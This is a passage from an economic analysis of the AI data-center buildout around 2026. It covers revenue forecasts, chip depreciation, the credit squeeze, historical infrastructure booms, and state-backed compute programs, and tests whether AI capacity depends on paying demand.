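The cloud companies' backlogs confirm Zitron's claim that demand is concentrated. But OpenAI and Anthropic's combined quarterly revenue more than doubled between the first and third quarters of 2026, and Anthropic now covers nearly all its operating costs. At Anthropic's ratio of computing costs to revenue, supporting $435 billion of computing would take about $750 billion in AI revenue. That is nearly six times the two companies' combined annualized revenue in autumn 2026, but they would reach it in less than two years at their recent growth rate. Zitron's conclusion therefore holds only if growth slows sharply and soon.

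The table compares the forecasts, with "about" marking conversions at today's costs.

| Forecast | Capital spending, 2026–2030 | Capacity around the end of 2030 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, September 2025 | No total | 64 times the computing power of 2025 | Triples every year |
| Europe 2031 | About $11–17 trillion | 370 gigawatts | Not stated, but would need about $5.4 trillion a year |
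| Citi, March 2026 | $8.9 trillion | About 210–310 gigawatts | $3.3 trillion over five years |
| Gartner, October 2026 | $7 trillion | About 170–250 gigawatts | At most $3.6 trillion for data centers through 2030 |
| Zitron, June 2026 | No forecast, but sees no reason for more | No forecast | Far below the $2 trillion needed |

The capacity forecasts differ by about a factor of two, which is little more than one year's growth at the current rate. The revenue assumptions differ much more. By 2030, Citi's figures imply about a quarter of the yearly revenue that a 370-gigawatt fleet would need.

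### A 40% cut that still leaves growth

The third premise of the demand argument is that the fleet stops growing if revenue falls short. The closest thing to a test came on November 13, 2026, when SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of accelerator spending 11 days after its previous release. The table combines figures from EconoTimes (*SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion*, 2026), 钛媒体 (*机构：将2028年全球AI加速器资本支出预期由1.04万亿美元下调至7580亿美元，降幅高达28%*) and 456X Semi-AI (*SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook*, 2026). The earlier forecasts for 2027 and 2029 are calculated from the percentage cuts.

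| Year | Earlier forecast | Revised forecast | Cut | Growth after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | about $392 billion | $392 billion | almost none | |
| 2027 | about $775 billion | $627 billion | 19% | 60% |
| 2028 | $1,040 billion | $758 billion | 28% | 21% |
| 2029 | about $1,350 billion | $796 billion | 41% | 5% |
| 2030 | $1,530 billion | $923 billion | 40% | 16% |

SemiAnalysis's two main reasons were that AI developers had added less annualized revenue in the third quarter and that lenders and shareholders had become more cautious, especially about projects not backed by a hyperscaler. A delay to 5.8 gigawatts of US data centers after the midterm elections mattered less.

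Spending still rises every year on the revised path and more than doubles between 2026 and 2030. The number of chips rises faster than spending because much of the cut to the forecast comes from lower prices. 456X Semi-AI report that the total area of silicon in accelerators, a measure of how much the factories make, is only 15% lower in 2030 than in the earlier forecast. That area grows by 57% in 2029, when spending grows by just 5%.

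If each dollar continues to buy 49% more computing power every year, as it has recently, buyers on the revised spending path will have bought about as much by the end of 2030 as they would have bought by spring 2030 on the earlier path. A 40% cut in annual spending would therefore delay the fleet's growth by an estimated eight or nine months. The delay would be shorter if chip prices fell faster than in the earlier forecast.

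This counts against premise 3 as stated, though it supports a weaker version in which disappointing revenue slows growth. But the revision is only a forecast, and SemiAnalysis built the link to revenue into it by reducing the computing power that developers would add until their expected revenue could cover the cost. The revision therefore shows how strongly one well-informed firm thinks revenue affects orders. Testing whether revenue has that effect will require data on actual orders for 2028 and later.

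The disappointment may also be brief, since Anthropic's run rate rose more in October than in August and September combined. SemiAnalysis still expects AI developers to earn more revenue than the market consensus forecast. It cut its forecast because the average investor's expectations determine whether a project can raise money, even if those expectations are too low.

SemiAnalysis made most of its cuts to Nvidia, lowering its forecast of the company's 2030 computing revenue by 66%. It left its forecasts unchanged for Broadcom's chip volumes through 2030 and for Amazon's Trainium chips in 2027 and 2028. Nvidia sells more to small neoclouds, which now struggle to borrow, while Broadcom can guarantee its customers' debts. In this forecast, lower-than-expected revenue changes who owns the fleet of AI chips as well as how fast it grows.

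### The credit squeeze of autumn 2026

Parekh reports that worldwide issuance of AI-related debt fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September. In October, CoreWeave's shares lost almost a quarter of their value in one week, and its bond prices implied a more than 60% chance that it would miss payments. CoreWeave leases data centers for 15 years or more but rents out the capacity for shorter periods, so it depends on finding new customers at good prices. SB Energy, a data center developer that SoftBank controls, needs $174 billion to fulfill its contracts, mostly with OpenAI, and has put its planned share sale on hold.

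Stronger companies felt some of the strain. 董 reports in *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录* that developers of US data centers had to pay as much as 7.2% even on investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider relatively safe. The cost of insuring against a default by Meta or Oracle also rose sharply.

Doubts about AI revenue were only one possible cause of the September slowdown in AI bond issuance. Morgan Stanley called the slowdown a pause, according to 高 in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”，大摩判断：四季度或卷土重来*. Hyperscalers had done much of the year's borrowing before the autumn, data centers were running into trouble with permits and local politics, and rising interest rates across the economy had forced some projects to renegotiate their terms. Morgan Stanley expected borrowing to recover in the fourth quarter. It also forecast about $1.4 trillion of capital spending by six hyperscalers in 2027, well above the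 consensus of $1 trillion to $1.1 trillion.

Borrowing recovered, and by November 29 companies had issued $80 billion of AI-related debt that month, more than in any other month except June, according to 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026). That brought the year's total to $599 billion, compared with $226 billion in all of 2025. A Federal Reserve measure that uses a different definition had passed $680 billion by October, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

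Most of the money went to investment-grade borrowers, so the recovery in total borrowing doesn't mean weaker companies can borrow as easily as before. Anthropic raised about $81 billion by selling shares in November, while Nebius's chief executive said it had raised perhaps 20% of the cost of its 5 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis cut its forecasts before the full extent of November's borrowing was known, so its forecast for projects with strong backers may turn out too low.

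### Progress or diffusion

Whether AI revenue can reach several trillion dollars a year depends on where the growth comes from. It can come from existing models spreading to more customers, which You and Bye call "diffusion", or from the models improving, which they call "progress". Diffusion slows as a market fills up, but each step of progress may start a new round of diffusion.

Suppose that coding agents could eventually earn $400 billion a year, and that the ratio of their current annual revenue to the revenue still available triples every year. When revenue is $40 billion, $360 billion is still available, so the ratio is 1 to 9. A year later the ratio is 1 to 3, so revenue is $100 billion. Now suppose that in year 3, better models can do a second kind of work worth up to $1,200 billion a year, and that revenue from it starts at $120 billion and grows in the same way.

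| Year | Coding agents only | Growth | With the second kind of work | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40 billion | | $40 billion | |
| 1 | $100 billion | 2.5-fold | $100 billion | 2.5-fold |
| 2 | $200 billion | 2.0-fold | $200 billion | 2.0-fold |
| 3 | $300 billion | 1.5-fold | $420 billion | 2.1-fold |
| 4 | $360 billion | 1.2-fold | $660 billion | 1.6-fold |
| 5 | $386 billion | 1.1-fold | $986 billion | 1.5-fold |

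Both paths are identical through year 2, so forecasters can't tell from revenue in those years which path it will follow. They were in roughly this position at the end of 2026. The acceleration in OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue up to early 2026 is hard to explain by diffusion alone, but much of it came from coding agents, and growth slowed in the third quarter. The slowdown could be the start of saturation or a pause before AI takes on the next kind of work.

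Wider adoption alone could still support a large industry. You and Bye argue that if the two companies' combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027 and models then stop improving, AI will still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. Citi's forecast implies yearly revenue close to a trillion dollars in 2030. The 370-gigawatt fleet would need about five times that revenue, so models would probably have to take on much more work than they can do now.

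Zitron agrees that today's products can't justify the spending, which he says would pay off only if language models turned into something completely different. Epoch AI's high forecast relies on a version of that change, in which more computing power produces models that can automate a significant part of the economy. Forecasters can therefore agree about the limits of current products and still make very different forecasts for 2030.

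Builders have to order capacity before they know which of the two paths demand will follow. A company that orders in year 1 for delivery in year 3 needs capacity for $420 billion of revenue if the second kind of work arrives and for $300 billion if it doesn't. If it orders enough for progress and only diffusion happens, it will own 40% more capacity than its customers pay for.

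## What happens to existing chips when revenue falls short

A company that owns more capacity than its customers pay for can cut its orders, but it still has the chips. A fall in revenue can therefore slow the fleet's growth, stop it or shrink the fleet, and these take very different cuts in orders. If owners begin a year with F units of computing power, retire a share d of them and install P new units, they end the year with

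F × (1 − d) + P.

Suppose the fleet (F) is 100 units and owners retire 10% of it each year (d). If annual installations fall from 60 units to 30, the fleet still grows by 20 that year. It stops growing if installations fall to 10, which only replaces the retired chips, and it shrinks only if they fall below that. If owners install no new chips, 90 units remain after a year.

### Why owners keep running chips they regret buying

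The price of a chip is a sunk cost because the owner can't recover it by switching the chip off. An owner deciding whether to keep a chip running compares its rent with the costs that switching it off would avoid, mainly electricity, space and upkeep. A company deciding whether to buy a chip needs enough rent to cover the purchase price as well.

*How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) gives figures for an H100 bought in late 2023. The chip cost about $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage. It costs about $0.40 an hour to run and is rented for 6,132 hours a year, or 70% of the time. To recover $40,000 over five years at 10% interest, the owner needs about $10,550 a year, or $1.72 per rented hour. Adding the running cost brings this to $2.12.

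| Hourly rent | Buy another chip at this price? | Keep running the one already installed? |
|---|---|---|
| Above $2.12 | Yes | Yes |
| $0.40 to $2.12 | No | Yes |
| Below $0.40 | No | No |

H100s rented for $2.35 an hour on one-year contracts in March 2026. A 10% fall from that price would be enough to stop new orders, but owners would switch off their existing chips only if it fell by 83%.

The rental price of an A100, an older chip, has fallen from the $4.10 an hour Amazon charged in 2020 to a going rate of $1.02 to $1.58 by September 2026. Running one costs about $0.05 an hour for power and $0.36 for data center space. Even at $1.02, the rent covers those costs if customers rent the chip about 40% of the time. An owner that has to pay for the space anyway, as CoreWeave does under its long leases, saves only the $0.05 an hour for power by switching the chip off.

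### What takes chips out of service

Breakdowns remove few chips. On the Delta supercomputer, operators replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year, though the H100 rate is based on only two replaced cards and could easily be too low. An often-quoted failure rate of 9% a year comes from Meta's training of Llama 3, but Zeoli points out that Meta counted interruptions, and a restart fixes most memory errors. Even if 9% of chips failed permanently every year, 62% would be left after five years.

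Newer chips can replace older ones that still work. In *AI Chip Lifespans* (Princeton CITP, 2025), Mihir Kshirsagar explains that a data center short of power may earn more by using an old chip's electricity to run a new one. If a B100 uses twice as much power as an A100 and does five times the work, as in an example from the software engineer Sean Goedecke, it does 2.5 times as much work with the same electricity. But old chips are retired this way only when somebody buys new ones, so total computing power rises. After a bust, owners short of cash could keep their A100s running.

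Power contracts can give an owner a reason to keep its chips running or to shut them down. An owner that must pay for electricity whether or not it uses it has even less reason to switch off. But a site's power rights may be worth more to someone else than the computers on it. When the former Bitcoin miner Poolin filed for bankruptcy in 2026, the opening bid for its two Texas sites, including land, power rights and equipment, was $52 million, according to The Block's *Former bitcoin miner Poolin files Chapter 11*. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, similarly expects most of the value of failed neoclouds to be in their powered sites, and expects financially strong companies to buy them at a discount.

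Bankruptcy usually changes who owns the chips and what they are worth. An expert quoted in *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 2026) expects the assets to survive under new owners at new prices. A buyer that pays a quarter of the original cost can profit at rents that ruined the first owner. The handover may still interrupt service. A 2025 loan to xAI allows lenders to take over its Colossus cluster and rent it out if the company defaults. In *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, McNulty (2026) doubts that they could run it well without the team that knows the equipment.

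### The dispute over how long AI chips stay useful

Companies depreciate a chip by spreading its cost over its expected useful life. A $40,000 chip adds $13,333 to annual expenses if it is expected to last three years, and $6,667 if it is expected to last six. The hyperscalers used to assume that servers last three or four years and now mostly assume five or six. In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused them of inflating their profits this way and estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

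According to SpaceDaily, Burry and Kshirsagar both put the realistic life of a chip at two or three years, mainly because Nvidia now releases a better one every year. Fortune (2025) quotes an estimate of one or two years. Kshirsagar adds that the companies able to house used chips are largely the ones trying to get rid of them. In December 2025, H100s rented for about $2.10 an hour, down from a peak of more than $8, and Princeton CITP interpreted this price as running costs plus a small margin.

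Nvidia, however, says that customers' experience supports chip lives of four to six years. Analysts at Alpine Macro argue that new software also makes old chips faster (reported in Fortune, 2025). Google's cloud kept its P100 chips until nine years after their launch, and in August 2026 CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs to 2029.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Epoch AI measured how many years chips spend in frontier training, which is weak evidence of how long they can serve customers.

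| Measure of a chip's life | Years |
|---|---|
| Critics' estimates of economic life | 1–3 |
| Use in frontier training, five recent designs | 2.3–4.5 |
| Repayment of loans secured on chips | 3–5 |
| Hyperscalers' accounts | 5–6 |
| Time from launch to retirement at Google's and Microsoft's clouds | 7–9 |

Zeoli calculates that the 2023 H100 earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. At current rents it would earn about $12,000 a year after that, so about half of its six-year earnings would come in the first two years. The critics are right that a chip's earning power falls quickly, though it does keep working, as the companies say. A company that buys chips just before a bust misses their highest-earning years, even if they run for a decade.

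Cooper (2026, *Hyperscaler depreciation*) isn't persuaded that the companies' estimates of how long their equipment will last are unreasonable, because firms that replace equipment on different schedules should report different lives. In 2025 Amazon shortened the life of some of its servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened most of its own to five and a half. Amazon also took a charge of about $920 million on equipment it was retiring early, which shows that optimistic estimates can lead to losses later.

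Events since then favor the longer estimates. Kshirsagar expected that once Nvidia's Blackwell chips became common, H100s in data centers short of power would not be worth running at any rent. Blackwell chips did become common, but H100 rents rose. The rise came during a shortage, so it doesn't show what old chips would earn in a glut.

Rajgopal (2026) explains in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that US rules make a company write equipment down to its market value when the cash it expects from the equipment falls below the value in its accounts. The equipment can keep running after the write-down. The write-down affects the size of the fleet mainly through later orders, since lower reported profits could make it harder to raise money.

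### Railways in the 1840s and fiber after 2001

Investors have overbuilt infrastructure before, sometimes on a larger scale relative to the economy. The US figures for past booms come from Parekh. The British figure is converted from an estimate in Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), which puts railway investment in 1847 at the equivalent of more than $1 trillion in the US economy when he wrote.

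| Boom | Peak investment as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| British railways, 1847 | About 7% |
| AI, United States | 3.6% |
| US railroads | 2.2% |
| US internet and telecom | 1.1% |
| US electrification | 0.5% |

Epoch AI puts AI spending much lower, at 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom. The higher estimate may include spending outside the US. Gartner expects worldwide spending of nearly $1 trillion in 2026, which would be a little over 3% of US GDP.

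In Britain, Parliament had to approve each new railway. It approved 4,538 miles in 1846 and only 8 miles in 1850. Yet investment in 1850 was higher than in any year before 1845, because shareholders preferred small returns on finished lines to nothing on abandoned ones. The writer Charlotte Brontë owned railway shares that were issued at £50, had once risen to £120, and were down to £20 by the end of 1849.

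Britain's 1840s railways were overbuilt in that they earned too little, though trains ran on them. Companies never built about a third of the miles approved during the boom, and larger railways took over many of the weaker lines. It is hard to say when traffic caught up with capacity. After a smaller boom collapsed in 1837, many of its lines succeeded within a few years, which encouraged investors to expect the same in the 1840s. Odlyzko finds that by the 1860s Britain was having another railway boom, with about as much real investment as in the 1840s.

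*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the start of the US telecom boom to 1997 and the bust to 2000. The American Prospect, citing the New York Times, reported that companies had spent $35 billion in two years laying 100 million miles of optical fiber and had put only 5% of it into use. Wholesale prices for network capacity fell 99% within two or three years, according to Lightwave's *Bandwidth price collapse*. In 2003 Singapore Technologies Telemedia paid $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing, a bankrupt network company that had listed $22 billion of assets the year before.

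Companies may have overbuilt less than the unused fiber suggests. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* finds that many US carriers were swapping or leasing space on one another's routes, and that the routes they physically built were not excessive. Odlyzko (2023), in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, has the impression that much of the fiber from around 2000 was never used, because better fiber arrived first. Some companies ran the new fiber through empty conduits left over from the boom. More than 20 years later, he was still looking for solid data.

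Customers for AI chips would have to arrive even sooner. Fiber and track can last for decades, whereas SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026) gives chips a cycle of three to six years. The buildings, substations and grid connections are more like the empty conduits. CFO Dive reports that Microsoft recently extended the expected life of its data centers and offices from 15 years to 25. If demand returned ten years after a bust, most of the old chips would be useless, but companies could install new chips at the old sites without waiting years for power.

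Idle chips are also easier to start using than unused fiber, which needs equipment at both ends before it can carry data. An installed chip with power can run a model almost immediately.

### A large fleet with few customers

This possibility is a problem for premise 4, that large fleets exist mainly in economies that already rely on AI. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chip makers will have sold about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Suppose deliveries then stopped and customers rented only half of the chips. The other 25 million would be more than the roughly 16 million needed to run Karnofsky's 317 million human-level copies.

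Chip rents would probably fall toward running costs, as they did for network capacity. Renting 16 million H100-equivalents for a year would cost about $56 billion at $0.40 an hour each, compared with about $330 billion at $2.35. A single company could afford $56 billion, which is close to what OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026. AI systems earning their own money, as in Karnofsky's scenario, could rent nearly six times as many chips per dollar at the lower price.

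The fleet would eventually shrink if nobody replaced old chips. The table shows how much of the fleet's computing power would remain after deliveries stopped, assuming sales had been growing 2.5-fold a year and every chip retired at the same age.

| Years without new chips | Chips last three years | Chips last six years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 64% | 98% |
| 3 | None | 94% |
| 4 | | 84% |
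| 5 | | 60% |
| 6 | | None |

The fleet shrinks slowly at first because most of its chips are new, then quickly because owners bought so many of them at the same time. The six-year column is more realistic for a bust, since owners would have fewer new chips to replace the old ones.

A complete halt in deliveries is also an extreme case. If chips last six years, deliveries would have to fall by about 99% for the fleet to shrink in the first year. Even if chips last only three years, deliveries would have to fall by 84%. If performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, replacing a six-year-old chip's computing power would cost about 9% of the chip's original price. That improvement might slow in a bust, because chip makers would have less money for research.

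So a bust could leave a large, cheap and partly idle fleet of chips for perhaps two to five years in an economy that had not come to depend on AI. That would be a counterexample to the strong version of premise 4, but the weak version could still be true. The chips might not stay idle that long, because companies that couldn't justify using AI at $2.35 an hour might build it into their work at $0.40. The economy would then come to rely on AI several years after the chips arrived.

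## Capacity built for strategic reasons by governments and companies

Some chips sit idle because their owners never depended much on customers. Governments may build data centers for national security or to develop a poor region. Companies may build because they fear losing a race, and chip makers may help their buyers raise the money. These cases count against premise 1, that companies and governments build AI capacity only where they expect customers to pay for it. How strongly they count against it depends on how large these projects are and how many of them don't rely on customers.

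### Government programs

China has the largest state program. Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reports that the government is preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of data centers, and that state firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom will run most of them. According to The Decoder, the money would come mainly from very long-term government bonds and state investment funds, along with bank loans and private capital. At least 80% of the technology would have to be Chinese.

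That last rule makes sense for a government that worries about losing access to American chips, but a buyer who only wanted cheap computing would have no reason for it. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Paul Triolo of the Asia Society finds the plan much more concerned with security than the previous one. The plan also supports government purchases of computing services, which would make the state a customer as well as a builder.

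Industrial policy is another motive. Damien Ma of Carnegie China points out in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026) that China's biggest data center clusters are in regions such as Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, which have more wind and solar power than they can use. China's latest energy plan treats computing as a way to use up the surplus.

Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) notes that officials had already given the $295 billion figure in January 2025, as the total investment they expected the buildout to generate. That is about $60 billion a year, or 8% of the $760 billion that American hyperscalers are set to spend in 2026.

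Gulf states want AI to replace some of their oil income, and they want closer ties with the United States. The United Arab Emirates plans 5 gigawatts of data centers, led by G42, an AI company that the country's national security adviser controls. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the UAE got access to Nvidia's chips and in return agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, will cost $30 billion. Its first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, and in mid-November IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) still described them only as "supposed to be live this year".

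Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026. Officials have since considered spreading the rest of the project across the country, putting some of it underground and adding air defenses. These measures would raise costs without bringing in more customers, which suggests that the government wants the capacity for more than the rental income.

Humain, which is owned by Saudi Arabia's state investment fund, aims for 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2030 and 6.6 by 2034. In early 2026, all the kingdom's data centers, AI and non-AI, drew 467 megawatts, according to IT Business Net's *Gigawatts Are Announced. Megawatts Must Be Energized* (2026). That was 27 megawatts more than three months earlier. The country would have to add capacity twice as fast as it did in those three months to reach even its national target of 1.5 gigawatts by the end of 2030.

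Public money plays a smaller part elsewhere. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories" in February 2025, as part of a plan to raise €200 billion, and expects companies to pay much of the cost. India approved about $1.25 billion for its AI program in 2024 and uses part of it to subsidize the rental of privately owned chips. In the United States, private money funds the $500 billion Stargate project, which OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House in January 2025. The federal government has mostly helped by speeding up permits, opening federal land and letting companies deduct equipment costs immediately.

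| Program | Promised | Running | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | $295 billion over five years | State telecom firms own about 8 gigawatts of data centers of all kinds | Pays a large part |
| UAE | 5 gigawatts | First 200 megawatts due in 2026 | Leads through G42 |
| Saudi Arabia | 6.6 gigawatts by 2034 (Humain) | 467 megawatts of all kinds, early 2026 | Owns Humain, which is seeking outside capital |
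| European Union | €20 billion fund | Jupiter, a public supercomputer with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, since 2025 | Pays part |
| India | $1.25 billion | About 38,000 chips in late 2025 | Subsidizes rent |
| United States | $500 billion, private (Stargate) | 56 gigawatts of data centers of all kinds, nearly all private | Permits, and gives tax relief |

The American and Chinese capacity figures come from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), which counts data centers building by building. It puts China's total at more than 24 gigawatts, a third of it held by state telecom firms.

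### Idle data centers in China

China offers the best evidence that AI capacity can go unused when officials build it without waiting for customers. By June 2026, China had more than 500 AI computing centers in use and nearly 400 more planned or under construction, according to Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026). CAICT, a state research institute, found that Chinese AI centers offered about 3.8 billion chip-hours in 2025 and that users took up only 1.4 billion (37%).

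Local officials had good reason to build anyway, because their superiors judged them on how much investment they attracted and how many racks they installed. The companies that might have rented the chips cared instead about the cost of running a model. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* describes provinces using subsidies, tax breaks and cheap rent to compete. Chen (2026), in *Backlash vs boom*, found that towns and counties joined the competition, sometimes at the expense of major cities.

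Some claims about idle capacity are exaggerated, though. A JPMorgan report cited an estimate that up to 80% of Chinese data centers may be idle, but Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) objects that this lumps AI centers together with ordinary ones. It also lists five measures that people call utilization, from the share of racks with equipment in them to the share of capacity that earns revenue. One center in western China had equipment in fewer than half its racks and used less than 30% of what it had installed, so its utilization could be reported as under 50%, under 30% or, by multiplying the two, under 15%.

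An often-quoted figure of 30% has a similar problem. Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026) explains how a Tencent Cloud manager, Zhang Jin, arrived at it. Chips run at about 60% of their rated speed when loaded, and are loaded about half the time, so they deliver 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of their rated output. Busy chips everywhere run below their rated speed, so by Zhang's numbers about half the capacity is idle, not 70%.

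By CAICT's figures, 2.4 billion chip-hours went unused, equivalent to about 270,000 chips sitting idle all year. That seems too low for all of China, since Huxiu reports that one Chinese manufacturer can make 2.6 million AI chips a year. A higher estimate starts from China's total AI computing capacity, which was 1,882 exaflops in March 2026. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, as Chinese statistics usually do, it equals about 1.9 million H100s. If 63% of that capacity were idle, it would equal 1.2 million H100s, or 6% of the AI computing power that chip makers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The true number is probably well below 1.2 million, because the large companies' chips are busy.

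Chinese AI companies can't get enough chips. Alibaba's chief executive says almost none of the chips in its cloud servers are idle, and the best-run platforms report utilization of 90% to 95%. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, attributes the unused capacity elsewhere in the country to incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between supply and demand. A speaker quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* says that places with cheap power lack customers, and that training needs large clusters while inference needs small ones. A company that wants to train a frontier model or answer users in Shanghai quickly has little use for a few hundred older chips in a remote province.

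So premise 1 fails here, since local governments built a lot of capacity without much evidence that anyone would pay for it. But Xi Jinping eventually asked in public whether every province really had to develop AI and computing power. The central government restated that data centers should be at least 60% utilized, and ruled out new large ones in cities where existing centers were below 50%. It also wants a national network to send work to underused sites. China's leaders have in effect imposed their own demand test, several years later than a private lender would have.

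### Companies that fear building too little

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. He said Google could use any excess equipment elsewhere in its business. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he thought investing too little was the greater risk.

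This can be a sensible policy even for a company that doubts the customers will come. Let p be the probability that the extra capacity turns out to be needed, M the loss from not having it, and W the money wasted if nobody needs it. Building is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × W.

If M is $500 billion and W is $50 billion, the company should build whenever p is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. It would be right to make such bets even though most of them would lose. These executives do expect customers to pay if AI succeeds, so premise 1 still holds in a weak form. But requiring only a one-in-ten chance of customers limits the fleet much less than requiring the forecast demand to arrive.

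The same calculation gives a different result for Anthropic because W is far larger for it than for Google or Meta, which can cover losses with advertising profits. Amodei has said that overestimating growth by a year could bankrupt Anthropic.

Those profits are now close to the limit of what they can fund. In the third quarter of 2026, the cash from Alphabet's operations covered only 82% of its capital spending, and some of that cash came from selling AI. Everlyn and colleagues report that China's largest internet companies, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, together spent $20 billion in the second quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and that for the first time on record all three spent more cash than they took in.

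A company in this position can still draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. But investors then get a say, and they may not share the founder's view of the race. The autumn's credit squeeze hurt neoclouds much more than hyperscalers, so Google and Meta could probably keep building ahead of demand for some time.

### Suppliers that finance their buyers

A chip maker has its own reason to keep construction going, since it gets paid when the chips are delivered. In August 2026, Nvidia signed memorandums of understanding with six financial firms (Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR) to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure over time (Apollo 2026). Recent sites have cost $32 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, so $500 billion would pay for 10 to 16 gigawatts. The parties had not yet signed final agreements, so the $500 billion was a target and had not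 been committed.

The platforms would work much like the arrangement for Anthropic's TPUs, with a separate company buying the chips and repaying investors from the rent. Gillespie (2026) reports that the chips will serve as collateral for new debt, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, approached only six firms and none refused.

Most of the money would come from outside investors, which Fortune (2026) says would limit Nvidia's risk and keep it off the company's balance sheet. But Nvidia may choose to guarantee up to $125 billion, a quarter of the total. To see why a supplier would do this, suppose that a chip costs $30 to make and sells for $100, and that the buyer can borrow only if the maker guarantees $25 of the debt. If the buyer defaults and the maker has to pay the full $25, it is still $45 better off than without the sale. Unlike the lenders who put up the rest of the money,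 a chip maker can therefore profit from sales to customers who default.

The main objection, made in SiliconANGLE's *Did Nvidia’s Jensen Huang just make the AI buildout too big* (2026), is that "independent capital is not independent demand." Projects may have different lenders, but if they all rent to the same few AI developers, one disappointment could hit them all at once. Much of the large cloud companies' backlog of contracted revenue comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests the customer base is less diverse than NVIDIA says.

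SiliconANGLE expects the platforms to delay a crash more than prevent one. If they go ahead, it puts the chance that a broad break in the AI boom begins in 2027 or 2028 at 25%, down from 35%, and the chance that it begins in 2029 or 2030 at 60%, up from 55%. By then the fleet would be larger, and operators would need to find customers for more chips.

Some arrangements are more directly circular. Google funds Anthropic and sells it computing, and Broadcom will lend Anthropic money to rent chips that Broadcom supplies. If a supplier invests $10 billion in a developer that spends all of it on the supplier's chips, the supplier reports $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. Anthropic does have paying demand, since its customers cover nearly all its costs. But chip sales can exceed paying demand for as long as suppliers are willing to fund the difference.

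### Sovereign projects that count on customers

Many "sovereign" projects, which governments promote as giving a country its own AI capacity, also plan to sell capacity to customers. In October 2026, Humain added 84 megawatts of Nvidia systems, and The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of those megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, writes that Humain is preparing to sell shares and raise billions from outside investors while the kingdom reins in its spending. She thinks Humain could have trouble finding customers.

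Companies in the Gulf see AI services and computing as possible exports. G42's chief executive has presented AI services as a possible export business for the UAE (EconoTimes, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*). DataVolt, a private Saudi developer, is building a $1 billion data center at Neom to sell computing abroad (Martin, 2026, *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*). Its chief executive expects Saudi Arabia to become one of the largest exporters of computing power within eight to ten years, as it already is of oil (Arab News, 2026, *Saudi Arabia bets on exporting computing, AI to the world*). China's state telecom firms rent out their data centers, and India pays its computing subsidy only when somebody uses the chips.

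This is a good reply to the claim that sovereign projects don't depend on paying demand. It gives less support to premise 4, that large fleets exist mainly in economies that already rely on AI. A Saudi data center running American customers' work would be a large fleet in a country whose own economy might hardly use it. A government that plans to sell capacity may also keep building when sales disappoint, as China's half-empty centers show.

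### How much would survive without customers

The figures above allow a rough estimate of the state-backed share of world capacity. State telecom firms in China own about 8 of the 111 gigawatts of data centers that Everlyn and colleagues count worldwide, or 7%. The $60 billion a year in China's plan is a similar share, 6% of the nearly $1 trillion in capital spending on AI infrastructure that Gartner expects worldwide in 2026. The Gulf states add less than 1% so far. If 60% of this state-backed capacity depends on outside customers, as in Humain's latest expansion, only about 3% of the world total would go ahead without them.

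Technology companies would also keep building some capacity without paying demand for AI. Hyperscalers' capital spending has grown by about 70% a year, so $760 billion in 2026 implies about $155 billion in 2023. AI brought in very little revenue then, so their older businesses alone justified roughly that much spending.

| What continues without AI revenue | Share of current building |
|---|---|
| State-backed capacity with no outside customers | About 3% |
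| All state-backed capacity | 6–8% |
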